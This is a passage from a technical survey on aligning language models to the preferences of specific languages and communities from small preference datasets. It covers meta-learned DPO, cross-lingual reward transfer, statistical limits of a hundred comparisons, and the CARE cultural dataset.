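Lin and colleagues used BLOOM and a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. In the main experiments, they used four of five Romance languages (French, Italian, Spanish, Catalan and Romanian) as sources and the remaining one as the target. They also adapted the small model to Arabic, Slovak, Indonesian, Malayalam and Kannada. The baselines were training on the target pairs alone and joint training on the sources followed by training on the same target pairs. The table gives BLOOM's win rates (%) against its untuned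 version for the DPO version of the method.

| Target | Target pairs | Meta-learning | Joint training | Target pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100 | 59.90 | 58.48 | 52.05 |
| French | 8,000 | 65.17 | 56.90 | 64.92 |
| French | 40,000 | 71.40 | 73.74 | 67.40 |
| Catalan | 100 | 55.85 | 53.57 | 50.37 |
| Catalan | 8,000 | 66.75 | 63.93 | 59.46 |
| Catalan | 40,000 | 68.16 | 71.08 | 68.16 |
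| Romanian | 100 | 62.75 | 58.15 | 57.33 |
| Romanian | 8,000 | 64.47 | 63.00 | 59.12 |
| Romanian | 40,000 | 67.29 | 69.56 | 65.27 |

With 100 pairs, meta-learning beat training on the target language alone by 5 to 8 points and joint training by 1 to 5. With 40,000 pairs, joint training did better than meta-learning in all three languages. With the small model, however, meta-learning was still ahead at 40,000 French pairs, reaching 75.4%, compared with 65.6% for joint training and 54.0% for training on the French pairs alone.

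In Romanian, increasing the number of preference pairs from 100 to 40,000 raised BLOOM's win rate only from 62.75% to 67.29%. A model that hadn't improved at all would score 50%, so the run with 100 pairs already had about three quarters of the gain. We can't tell how much of that gain came from the 100 pairs and how much the model had already learned from French, Italian, Spanish and Catalan, because the results don't include a win rate for the meta-trained model before it saw any Romanian pairs. The results therefore don't establish that 100 pairs contain most of what there is to learn about Romanian preferences.

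The abstract reports improvements of "up to 33.4%". This matches the percentage-point gap for the small model in Indonesian with the reinforcement-learning version, where meta-learning scored 82.07% and training on Indonesian pairs alone scored 48.67%. The gap is so large partly because training on Indonesian pairs alone did slightly worse than no training at all. Joint training scored even lower, at 44.17%.

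An example that Lin and colleagues print gives an idea of what the small model gained. A Romanian prompt asks for three marketing strategies that would help companies turn more visitors to their websites into customers. The untuned model replies in English, mostly with questions of its own. After plain DPO on 100 pairs it writes broken Romanian without three recognisable strategies. The meta-learned model writes mainly in Romanian and recommends, among other things, promoting a newsletter, although some of its phrases are malformed. This is a real improvement, and a judge could notice it without knowing anything about Romania. (Length does not explain the higher win rates. The ranking of the three methods in the Romance languages stayed the same after a correction for it.)

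Larger models already write fluent Romanian, so they would have less basic competence to gain in an experiment. Any improvement would therefore be better evidence that they had learned norms.

### Where the labels came from

Okapi, the main dataset in these experiments, uses rankings by ChatGPT rather than by speakers of the target languages. People wrote only about 200 of the instructions, all in English, and language models expanded these into 158,000. ChatGPT ranked responses to 42,000 of them in each language. The project page, *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*, describes a two-turn dialogue in which ChatGPT first translated the instruction and responses into English, then ranked the translations from 1 to 4, with no ties allowed.

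One of the three criteria was naturalness, but ChatGPT judged it from the English translation. A stilted Romanian sentence can become natural in English, or the reverse. Translation also erases some local norms. Romanian has a familiar and a polite word for "you", *tu* and *dumneavoastră*, and using *tu* in a letter to an elderly neighbour would be rude. If two responses differ only in this word, their English translations may be identical, yet ChatGPT must still rank one above the other. That ranking is arbitrary, and a model trained on it learns nothing about politeness in Romanian.

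The judges that Lin and colleagues used were also trained on these rankings, so the same labeller set the standard in every language and the win rates can't show local differences in preference. The design is still reasonable for a study of sample efficiency, because a fixed standard makes it possible to compare methods.

### Adapting to French from near and distant languages

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues kept French as the target language and varied the source languages. They meta-trained BLOOM on three groups of four languages and adapted each resulting model to 100 French pairs. The first group was Romance (Romanian, Catalan, Italian and Spanish), the second was Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, and the third was Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. Over three runs, the win rates of all three groups overlapped within their standard errors, and the second group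 had the highest average. Using two Romance languages instead of four made little difference.

If the method transferred cultural preferences, Spanish and Italian data should prepare a model for French readers better than Bengali and Malayalam data. The result fits better with the transfer of a notion of response quality shared across languages, in which a good response answers the question, stays in the user's language and doesn't repeat itself. This is an inference, since Lin and colleagues tested the effect of linguistic distance and did not measure culture.

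The small model's results suggest the same thing. Its largest gains over plain DPO, about 28 points each, were in Romanian and Indonesian, the target languages in which Lin and colleagues say the untuned model was least competent. A weak model has more basic faults, and correcting them needs no local knowledge. The gain in Malayalam was only 11 points, though, so the pattern isn't perfect.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the French result is that ChatGPT labelled all the data. The Hindi and Spanish rankings may agree because the same model produced both of them in English, and people in India and Spain might not share ChatGPT's notion of quality. The prompts also come from one pool of English instructions, few of which would involve local norms. French may be an unusually easy target because BLOOM's pretraining data contained a lot of it. Three runs per group are also too few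 to detect a small advantage for the Romance languages. Separating these explanations would require preference pairs labelled by people in each country, with prompts on which the countries are known to differ.

### Reward models in a foreign language

An earlier study, by Wu and colleagues in 2024, did use labels from people to train reward models for two tasks. The labels for summarisation were ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and those for open-ended dialogue were comparisons in English, Spanish and Russian. The researchers then used a reward model from one language to improve a model that wrote in another, either through reinforcement learning or by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

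For the best language pairs, human raters preferred responses from a model aligned using a reward model trained on another language's ratings over those from the unaligned model more than 70% of the time. Surprisingly, these foreign reward models sometimes produced better results than one trained on ratings in the target language.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language is harder to exploit. A Spanish reward model might, for example, learn by accident to give high scores to summaries containing a certain Spanish word, and a Spanish language model could then learn to overuse that word. A German reward model would instead favor a German word, which the Spanish model will hardly ever write. To check this, they predicted each reward model's scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model worked in its own language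 and 63% when it worked in another, a small difference in the predicted direction. Reward models trained on translated data also did slightly worse, with an average win rate of 57.5% against 58.8% for direct transfer. This gives the explanation some further support, because translating the data brings back target-language words that can be exploited, although translation errors could also account for the gap.

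Similarity between languages did not predict how well preferences transferred. Vietnamese, for example, was the best source language for English summaries under reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues also tested whether transfer worked better between languages that shared each of 123 features of grammar and sound. Four features passed the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the about six expected by chance, and none passed after a correction for the number of tests.

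This makes the shared-quality interpretation of the French experiment more plausible, because the labels came from different people in different languages. But the evidence comes from tasks in which the standard of quality varies little from place to place. A summary should be accurate and cover the main points in Hanoi as well as in Berlin. Wu and colleagues express the same reservation about culture, and they studied only languages with relatively plentiful data.

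A small local dataset contains accidental patterns as well as local preferences, so a developer who compares local and foreign labels by general quality may find that the foreign labels do better. But where local preferences differ from foreign ones, a reward model trained on foreign labels will be wrong, however robust it is, because its data never included the local preference.

### Transfer without any local labels

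More recent methods use no human preferences from the target language. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from a model that has been through DPO in English. Such a model implicitly defines a reward function, $\beta \log \rho(y)$ in the notation used above for DPO, which measures how much more probable the training has made a response. Yang and colleagues apply this function to other languages. For example, the model writes ten responses to a prompt in Spanish. They then replace the prompt with its English original, add an instruction to answer in Spanish, and compute the reward of each response, minus a penalty for length. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, and the model trains on such pairs in all the languages at once.

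Two rounds of training raised the average win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against GPT-4 Turbo from 13.7% to 26.4% across English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The rates are low because GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model. With a correction for response length, the average rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate run on languages with less data, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

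Yang and colleagues' labels agreed most with GPT-4o's verdicts when the prompt was in English and the responses were left in their original language, such as Spanish. On 100 pairs per language, the two agreed 66% of the time on average. Agreement fell to 59% when the prompt was also in the original language, and to 52%, which is close to chance, when the responses were translated into English instead.

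This experiment is a useful control for the question of local preferences. Win rates rose by about 10 points in Bengali and 15 in Thai, even though no speaker of either language chose between responses. A similar rise after training on 100 local pairs is therefore not evidence that the model has learned a local preference. Yang and colleagues describe their aim as general multilingual alignment and leave cultural alignment to future work.

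*CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) deals with conflicts between languages. Training on several languages at once can make a model worse in some of them, because an update that lowers the loss in one may raise it in another. The model writes four responses to each of 100 prompts in each of ten languages, scores its own responses using an English scoring prompt, and trains on pairs made up of the best and the worst. After the first round, a filter removes half of the pairs.

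The filter begins with a running average of the gradient for each language. If the gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ of two languages point in conflicting directions, so that their product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_A \leftarrow g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2}\, g_B.$$

The sum of the corrected gradients is a shared direction for all ten languages. The filter then computes the gradient of every new preference pair and keeps the half of the pairs whose gradients align best with this direction.

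After five rounds, GPT-4o rated Llama 3 trained on the filtered pairs above the original model on 72.6% of prompts, compared with 66.5% for training on all pairs. Training on the least aligned half gave only 64.1%. The filter also helped in three languages that were not in the training data. In Hindi, for example, the win rate was 73.8% with the filter and 65.0% without it.

In this experiment the discarded pairs were probably mostly noise, because the model was scoring its own answers. With labels from people, the same filter could be harmful, because the gradient of a local difference will tend to conflict with the shared direction. Suppose pairs from nine languages teach a model to recommend an odd number of flowers because such bouquets look better, and a few Romanian pairs about funerals teach it to recommend an even number. The filter would probably drop the Romanian pairs, since it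 cannot distinguish them from careless labels. Li and colleagues did not test this case, but the techniques that raise average win rates most efficiently may be the wrong ones for community-specific alignment, at least without a separate check on local differences.

### What else the transfer may carry

The evidence so far suggests that general response quality transfers easily between languages. Opinions and assumptions in the source data might transfer with it. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) looked for such side effects by comparing nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training, from the raw language model to the finished chatbot.

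For opinions, they used 245 questions from international surveys that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of respondents who chose it. Every alignment procedure in the study increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. There was no clear change relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia.

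Dialects of English showed a related effect. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before alignment, their accuracy for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers differed by about one percentage point. Alignment improved accuracy for all three groups, but the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points in favour of American speakers. Most of that increase came from training on example answers, which precedes preference tuning.

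A language model also does not always pick up the biases of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues gave the Starling reward model 554 questions about countries from Reddit. On average, it scored 99.4% of other countries lower than the United States. The chatbot trained with this reward model did not seem to have picked up the bias.

The study tested 2023 models with 7 billion parameters that were aligned mostly in English and not later adapted to another language. It therefore does not show whether 100 local pairs would undo the shift towards American opinions. The later experiment by Oh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would, since tuning on a country's own choices corrected only 27% of the cases in which people there had disagreed with the original reward model.

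In their caveat about biases and normative assumptions, Lin and colleagues also mention safety standards carried over from the large languages, which deserve attention because a user may not notice them. Spain permits euthanasia under certain conditions and Romania does not, so a model that learned from Spanish data how to discuss it could give a Romanian family misleading advice in fluent Romanian. Lin and colleagues measured how often their models refuse to answer and found rates below 2% for the meta-learned versions. But they used the same kind of ordinary prompts as for the win rates, which rarely give a model reason to refuse, so the low refusal rates don't show whose standard the model would apply to the Romanian family's question.

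## What a hundred comparisons can reveal about a community

A model trained on French and Spanish preferences already favours some answer to almost any Romanian prompt before it is trained on any Romanian pairs. How far 100 pairs can shift those preferences is partly a statistical question, and simple arithmetic can answer much of it.

### The starting point as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the data, and an estimate combines the prior with the data. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that MAML, the algorithm behind the Romanian result, can be read this way. They assume that each task has its own best parameters, scattered around a shared centre, $\theta$. Meta-training estimates $\theta$ from the source tasks. A few gradient steps from $\theta$ on a new task then give a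 compromise between fitting the new data and staying near $\theta$. For linear regression, this compromise is exactly the Bayesian estimate under a bell-shaped prior centred on $\theta$, and the number and size of the steps set the prior's strength. For neural networks, the correspondence is only approximate.

A case with one parameter $\phi$ shows what this implies for rare topics. Suppose the loss on the new data is $\frac{h}{2}(\phi-\phi^*)^2$, so that $\phi^*$ fits the data best and $h$ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. After $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ from $\theta$, the parameter is

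$$\phi_k = \phi^* + (1-\alpha h)^k\,(\theta-\phi^*).$$

If every pair bears on the parameter and $\alpha h$ is 0.1, then 30 steps leave only 4% of the original distance to $\phi^*$. If only 5% of the pairs bear on it, the average loss is a twentieth as steep, and 86% of the distance remains. The same training run can therefore teach the model the general features of the Romanian data but leave its behavior on rare topics close to what it learned from the source languages.

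More training steps would close the gap, but the model would also fit chance patterns in a small sample, so developers stop early. Lin and colleagues trained BLOOM for up to 200 steps on the 100 pairs and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. That loss is an average, so a rare topic contributes little to it.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, give an idea of how much a good starting point can contribute. They simulated users with different preferences about how a model should explain things. On their scale, a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's full list of preferences scores 100. Responses based only on the population's average preferences scored between 72 and 82 on four sets of tasks. Asking each user five questions raised the scores by only 4 to 6 points.

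### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 5% of prompts concern mourning customs, and that each of these comes with a response A, which follows the source countries' manners, and a response B, which follows the local custom. The source data favour A 80% of the time, and this prior has the weight of 20 observations, as if the model had already seen 16 choices of A and 4 of B. In the community, people choose A only 30% of the time. After $n$ relevant comparisons, of which $a$ went to A, the estimated preference for A is

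$$\frac{16+a}{20+n}.$$

A random set of 100 comparisons will include about five relevant ones, and raters will choose A in an average of 1.5 of those five. This lowers the model's estimate of the preference for A from 80% to 70%. Even if all five raters chose B, the estimate would be 64%, and the model would still favour A, the wrong response.

| Relevant comparisons | Random comparisons needed to get them | Expected estimate for A |
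|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 100 | 70% |
| 30 | 600 | 50% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 38% |

The model starts to favour B only after more than 30 relevant comparisons, which would take about 600 random ones to obtain. If community members wrote the prompts so that every comparison concerned mourning, just over 30 would be enough, so 100 comparisons could correct the model on about three such customs.

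More generally, if the prior has weight $w$ and favours A with probability $p$, and the community chooses A with probability $q$, the estimate falls below one half when

$$n > w\,\frac{p-0.5}{0.5-q}.$$

Reaching the threshold takes 15 relevant comparisons when $q$ is 10% but 120 when $q$ is 45%, so a near-unanimous custom is much easier to learn than a slight majority preference.

Giving the prior less weight would speed up the correction but make the model more sensitive to mistakes. Three careless votes for B would lower an 80% estimate to 70% if the prior had a weight of 20, and to 32% if it had a weight of 2. The heavier prior works better on topics where the community agrees with the source data. Few-sample adaptation raises average quality because there are many such topics.

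A more optimistic estimate treats each label as one bit of information. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu et al., 2026) describes $N$ binary preferences as an $N$-bit representation of a user, which can distinguish up to $2^N$ sets of preferences. For 100 pairs this upper limit is enormous, but real labels don't come close to it. If people choose the locally favoured response only 70% of the time, one label carries about 0.12 bits of information about which response the majority favours. Five labels carry at most 0.6 bits, less than the one bit needed to settle a single yes-or-no question.

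### How much variation a small sample can show

Fitting a model to a community also requires knowing how much its members disagree. Suppose 100 people answer the same question and split about evenly. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion $p$ is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is about 10 percentage points either way. If 20 of the 100 are Baptists, the margin for Baptists alone is about 22 points. The Baptists and the other 80 would have to differ by more than roughly 25 points before one could be confident that the difference was real.

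These margins assume that everyone answers the same question, but preference datasets usually have one label for each of many prompts, which makes the problem worse. If raters choose the local response in 70 of 100 different comparisons, the community may be divided on all of them, or united in favour of the local response on 70 and against it on 30.

The margins also assume independent answers, but small projects often get many labels from a few people. Someone who likes formal letters will choose them again and again. If each of $k$ people gives $m$ answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is $r$, the $km$ answers are worth about

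$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 4 people, 25 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 answers are worth about 17, and the margin of error is about 24 points. Asking the same four people for more labels barely helps, because the formula never exceeds $k/r$, which is 20 here. Twenty people with five answers each would be worth about 56.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect in a small trial with real users. Each of the 28 volunteers made 15 test comparisons between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's standard one. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. If the 420 choices had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide. If clustering accounts for the whole difference, the choices gave as much information as about 92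 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.25 between choices by the same person.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Lin and colleagues also prove that their method converges, but the limit set by this arithmetic still applies. They replace the neural network in their proofs with a simpler model, in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, $r(x,y)=\phi^\top\psi(x,y)$. The features $\psi$ might include the response's length, its formality, or whether it recommends an even number of flowers.

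The main theorem concerns the starting point. It says that the expected distance between the starting point the algorithm finds, $\hat\phi_M$, and the ideal one, $\phi_M^*$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi_M-\phi_M^*\rVert \le \frac{2\alpha\sigma}{m_M}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the trial update, $\sigma$ measures how much the gradients differ between languages, and $m_M$ measures the curvature of the meta-learning loss around its minimum. A second theorem gives a bound of the same form for DPO.

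Lin and colleagues also compare how many gradient steps a model needs to reach the target language's optimum from the meta-learned start and from a start that used only target-language data. The estimated saving grows with how much preference training can still improve the model, and shrinks as the languages disagree more. The derivation compares upper limits on the number of steps, so the meta-learned start has a better guarantee but may not be faster in every case. Joint training on the source languages gets most of this benefit. The extra advantage of meta-learning depends on a geometric quantity that Lin and colleagues expect to be positive but don't prove to be.

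All of this rests on an assumption about coverage. Write $\Delta\psi$ for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. In every language, there must be some $\nu>0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top] \succeq \nu I.$$

The two responses in a pair must differ, on average, by at least some minimum amount in every direction of the feature space. If both responses to every funeral prompt recommend an odd number of flowers, the data contain no difference in that direction, $\nu$ is zero, and the guarantee fails. Weak coverage loosens the bound in the DPO theorem, where $m_M$ is proportional to $\nu^3$. Halving $\nu$ makes the bound eight times looser if $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ stay the same. The surveys discussed later suggest that real candidate responses are often too alike to provide good coverage.

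The bounds are tightest when $\sigma$ is small, that is, when the languages' labelled data change the model in similar ways. With ChatGPT as the only labeller, $\sigma$ could be small even if Romanians and Spaniards disagreed about many things. The adaptation results are also averages over languages from the same distribution as the source languages, so an unusual community may be much further from the starting point than the average language.

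The optimum in these results is whatever best fits the labels. Suppose ChatGPT and a panel of Romanian villagers label the same 100 pairs and disagree on 20 of them. Each disagreement reverses the sign of $\Delta\psi$, but the product $\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top$ stays the same because the two minus signs cancel. The coverage assumption therefore holds for the villagers' labels exactly when it holds for ChatGPT's. If the other assumptions hold too, the theorems guarantee convergence towards the optimum of whichever labeler's data is used.

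Finally, the step counts assume unlimited data. Lin and colleagues note that having only $n$ target pairs adds an error whose square shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and that this error is the same with or without meta-learning. Stopping early, as in the Bayesian reading, can reduce this error, but it does so by keeping the model closer to the source languages.

### When a few comparisons are enough

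The worked example assumed that the model could learn about mourning customs only from comparisons about mourning, and that the source data contained a single attitude to those customs. Both assumptions may be too pessimistic, because preferences on different topics are related and different communities share some of them. Russians and Bulgarians, for example, also bring an even number of flowers to funerals.

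Suppose instead that the source data come from many communities. Nine in ten choose response A 80% of the time, and one in ten chooses it 30% of the time. The best initial estimate of how often a new community will choose A is 75%. If four of its first five relevant choices are B, the probability that it belongs to the less common type rises from 10% to 86%, and the estimate for A falls to 37%. With the simple prior from the earlier example, the estimate after the same five choices would still be 68%. Five comparisons can therefore be enough if the prior is good and includes communities of the right type.

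Shenfeld and colleagues use this kind of structure for individuals. They assume that each person's reward function is a weighted sum of a few base functions shared by everyone:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y).$$

The base functions come from many people's choices, and a new person's answers only have to determine the weights $\lambda_i$. In one dataset, which combined the choices of about 1,500 people with labels from a language model, using more than six base functions helped little. Six weights are far easier to estimate than a whole reward model, and 10 to 20 answers were enough. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) takes a similar approach and needs a few dozen ranked pairs from a new user.

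Some evidence suggests that such patterns carry over to real people and to groups. Singh and colleagues trained a model on synthetic users to infer preferences from a few labelled examples, and real users preferred its answers to an unpersonalised model's 70% of the time. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) adapted models to the survey opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States and 14 countries. On average, it outperformed the best alternative methods by 7.1% for the groups and 8.4% for the countries.

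Bose and colleagues tested whether the correlations between preferences matter by removing them from their system. Its performance then stayed close to that of the population average, however many questions it asked. When the system included the correlations, an answer about one preference also improved its predictions for others.

The main limit of this approach is that it can only recombine what the shared functions already represent. If every base function gives the same score to a response with six roses and one with seven, the two responses have equal rewards under any weights, and the model will predict a 50% split no matter how many answers it receives. GPT-4 described Shenfeld and colleagues' base functions with labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Few-sample adaptation is a good fit for a community that differs from the source data in such matters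 of style, but a poor fit for one with a custom that is absent from that data. For example, data in Romance languages labelled by ChatGPT seems unlikely to supply a suitable prior for Romanian mourning customs.

### Choosing what to ask

Developers can also try to learn more from each answer through active selection, where an algorithm picks the comparisons that should be most informative. Shenfeld and colleagues choose pairs for which the predicted preference varies most across the weights still consistent with a person's earlier answers. In their tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

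An algorithm can choose the people as well as the questions. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for opinion surveys. In each round, a language model picks the question whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the group. A second model clusters members by their demographic attributes and earlier answers, and the system questions one person from each cluster. It then infers what everyone else would have said. When the system could question only 10% of respondents, the method improved predictions on one survey by over 12% in relative terms. A community could use such a method to spread a small number of questions over people with different views, although inferring a person's answers from those of similar people may again misrepresent anyone atypical.

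More answers don't always reduce uncertainty, because people may disagree or be inconsistent. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from variability that will remain. An algorithm that doesn't make this distinction could use many of its comparisons on a question that divides the community evenly.

Other experiments found much smaller benefits. In Bose and colleagues' tests, adaptive selection saved about one question per user compared with random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection during DPO on general helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction-following, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle, though it prevented some collapses in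 one small model's general ability. The paper suggests that the responses a modern model generates are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

That explanation is plausible for general quality, where almost any pair can teach a model something. It doesn't apply to a custom that comes up in 5% of prompts, because most of a random sample will be irrelevant to it. But an algorithm that selects for uncertainty may miss the custom too. In the worked example, the model starts with a fairly confident preference for the wrong response, so the algorithm would tend to select other topics. Someone who has organised a Romanian funeral would know to ask about the flowers. Developers could have community members write prompts they expect an outsider to get wrong, and use active selection only to choose among the resulting pairs.

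## Experiments with small sets of labels from the people concerned

To build CARE, their preference dataset for Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, Guo and colleagues asked native speakers who had lived abroad to search social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad", and to write questions about the customs they found. One question is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start.

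### Nine annotators and 3,490 questions

Most of the other questions came from existing collections. The annotators started with Aya, a large set of instructions and answers written by native speakers of many languages, and removed questions unrelated to culture, such as how many hearts an octopus has. In Arabic this left 457 of 14,210 questions. They also translated a few dozen questions per culture from English tests of cultural knowledge. These sources had very little on social norms and everyday common sense, so native speakers wrote 646 new questions on both.

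The finished dataset has 3,490 questions and 31,700 responses in five categories: cultural entities, opinions, social norms, common sense, and literacy (language, proverbs and slang). The main annotators were two Chinese and two Arab university students and five working Japanese graduates who had spent time abroad. People like this are good at noticing what an outsider would get wrong, but they are not representative of their societies, and two students cannot represent the whole Arab world.

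Nine more raters repeated part of the work, and their ratings were close to the original ones. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.84 and 0.92. Agreement was this high partly because Guo and colleagues left out controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated, and aimed for answers that reflect a consensus. For example, the reference answer on whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. CARE therefore tests whether a model can learn what educated native speakers agree on, and provides little evidence about disagreements within a community.

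For the main experiment, Guo and colleagues held out 150 test questions per culture. They ran DPO on the rest, with one preference pair per question (1,513 in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese). GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with answers written by people. Its scores correlated strongly with those of native annotators (0.93), though the reliability of such judges needs separate discussion. The table gives average scores before and after tuning.

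| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral, 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, nine of them by less than half a point. In a separate test with Chinese data, using a quarter of the pairs (fewer than 400) improved scores, and scores kept rising as more pairs were added.

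Prompting sometimes worked as well as tuning. With a role-play instruction and no training, Qwen scored 7.94 on the Chinese questions, compared with 7.61 for the tuned model. But role-play prompting lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07, so a developer could not rely on it.

### How much of the gain needs local raters?

Guo and colleagues compared CARE with three general-purpose preference datasets: translations of the English sets OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer3, a multilingual set with human labels. They report that CARE did better than generic sets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs. This range matches the dataset sizes in Arabic, where the translated sets were about three times as large as CARE, and Japanese, where OpenOrca was 17 times as large. In Chinese, the translated sets were only 10% to 30% larger. HelpSteer3 was smaller than CARE in both languages for which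 it had data.

The most striking result is in Japanese, where tuning on 12,900 translated OpenOrca pairs lowered the average score of all four models, while 757 pairs from CARE raised all four, though Mistral's only barely. The gap was much smaller in Arabic. UltraFeedback raised the models' scores by an average of 0.34 points and CARE by 0.45, so translated English preferences produced about three quarters of CARE's gain without any Arab raters. In Chinese, the corresponding average gains were 0.08 and 0.48.

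CARE differs from the generic sets in its topics as well as its raters, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the raters. The test questions are all about culture, and a model might improve on them simply by training on cultural questions, whoever supplied the labels. To help separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues' baselines include MAPO, a method that takes its preference signal from the model itself, applied to the CARE questions. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and language, MAPO raised scores by 0.27 points, compared with 0.38 for DPO on the native speakers' ratings. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that well over half of the improvement could come from the choice of questions. Native speakers chose those questions, so this is still a local contribution, though a different one from labelling.

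Guo and colleagues also varied which cultures the training questions were about. CARE includes questions in Chinese and Arabic about other places, such as the United States and Germany. They tuned Llama on 675 pairs in Chinese and 547 in Arabic, with each set all about the native culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. Foreign pairs alone gave the worst results on questions about the native culture. Adding native pairs raised the score from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, and the half-and-half mixture did best.

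If local data helped only by teaching local facts, replacing half of the native pairs with foreign ones should have made the results worse. One possible explanation is that a model that sees both German and Chinese table manners has to learn which belong to which culture. But with 150 test questions, a difference of 0.18 points in Chinese is too small to support a strong conclusion.

### Missing knowledge

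Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs basic cultural knowledge before preference learning can help. Mistral started with low scores in Chinese, and after tuning it fell from 3.03 to 2.43 on entities and from 2.43 to 2.20 on literacy. Qwen, which is excellent in Chinese, did not improve on Arabic entities. Llama's results complicate the conclusion, since it started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model. Of its gains that can be read by category, the largest were in opinions (4.16 to 5.90) and common sense (3.93 to 5.56), where general skill in answering questions may help a lot.

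An experiment in Japanese provides better evidence. Guo and colleagues applied the same CARE pairs to Llama, Gemma and Mistral models and to their Swallow versions, which other researchers had trained further on a large amount of Japanese text and then on Japanese instructions.

| Model | Original | Original with CARE | Swallow | Swallow with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
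| Gemma 2, 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral, 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

The further training in Japanese added 1 to 3 points. Guo and colleagues report that preference tuning then added another 0.2 to 0.4, though only 0.1 for Gemma. After both steps, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version, which reached 5.82.

This is expected from DPO, which only makes some responses more likely relative to others. If a model's training data explained a proverb but the model tends to give a vague answer, a few hundred pairs can teach it to prefer the precise one. Pairs about other proverbs won't supply a meaning that was missing from the training data. The Japanese literacy scores fit this account. CARE lowered the original Llama's score from 1.97 to 1.67, but raised the Swallow version's from 4.63 to 5.40.

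For a community with few preference pairs, some apparent misalignment may therefore come from gaps in the model's training data. A model trained on no text about Romanian funerals could memorise the rule about even numbers of flowers from a handful of pairs, but those pairs would not teach it about the memorial meal or the candles. In that case, collecting or licensing more text in the language might help more than collecting more labels.

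But some gaps in a model's knowledge matter more than others. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which test questions they could answer without looking anything up. The Japanese speakers could answer 93% of the questions about common sense and 87% about norms, but only 23% about literacy and 17% about entities. A model that scores poorly on entities may lack facts that most Japanese people don't know either. Community members could, however, confirm or correct what a model says about norms, which people seldom write down. When Guo and colleagues looked for answers on the web, searches in English returned better pages on norms and common sense than searches in the native languages, probably because foreigners ask about things that locals take for granted. Local annotators can contribute most on these two topics.

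### Learning from disagreement with a global model

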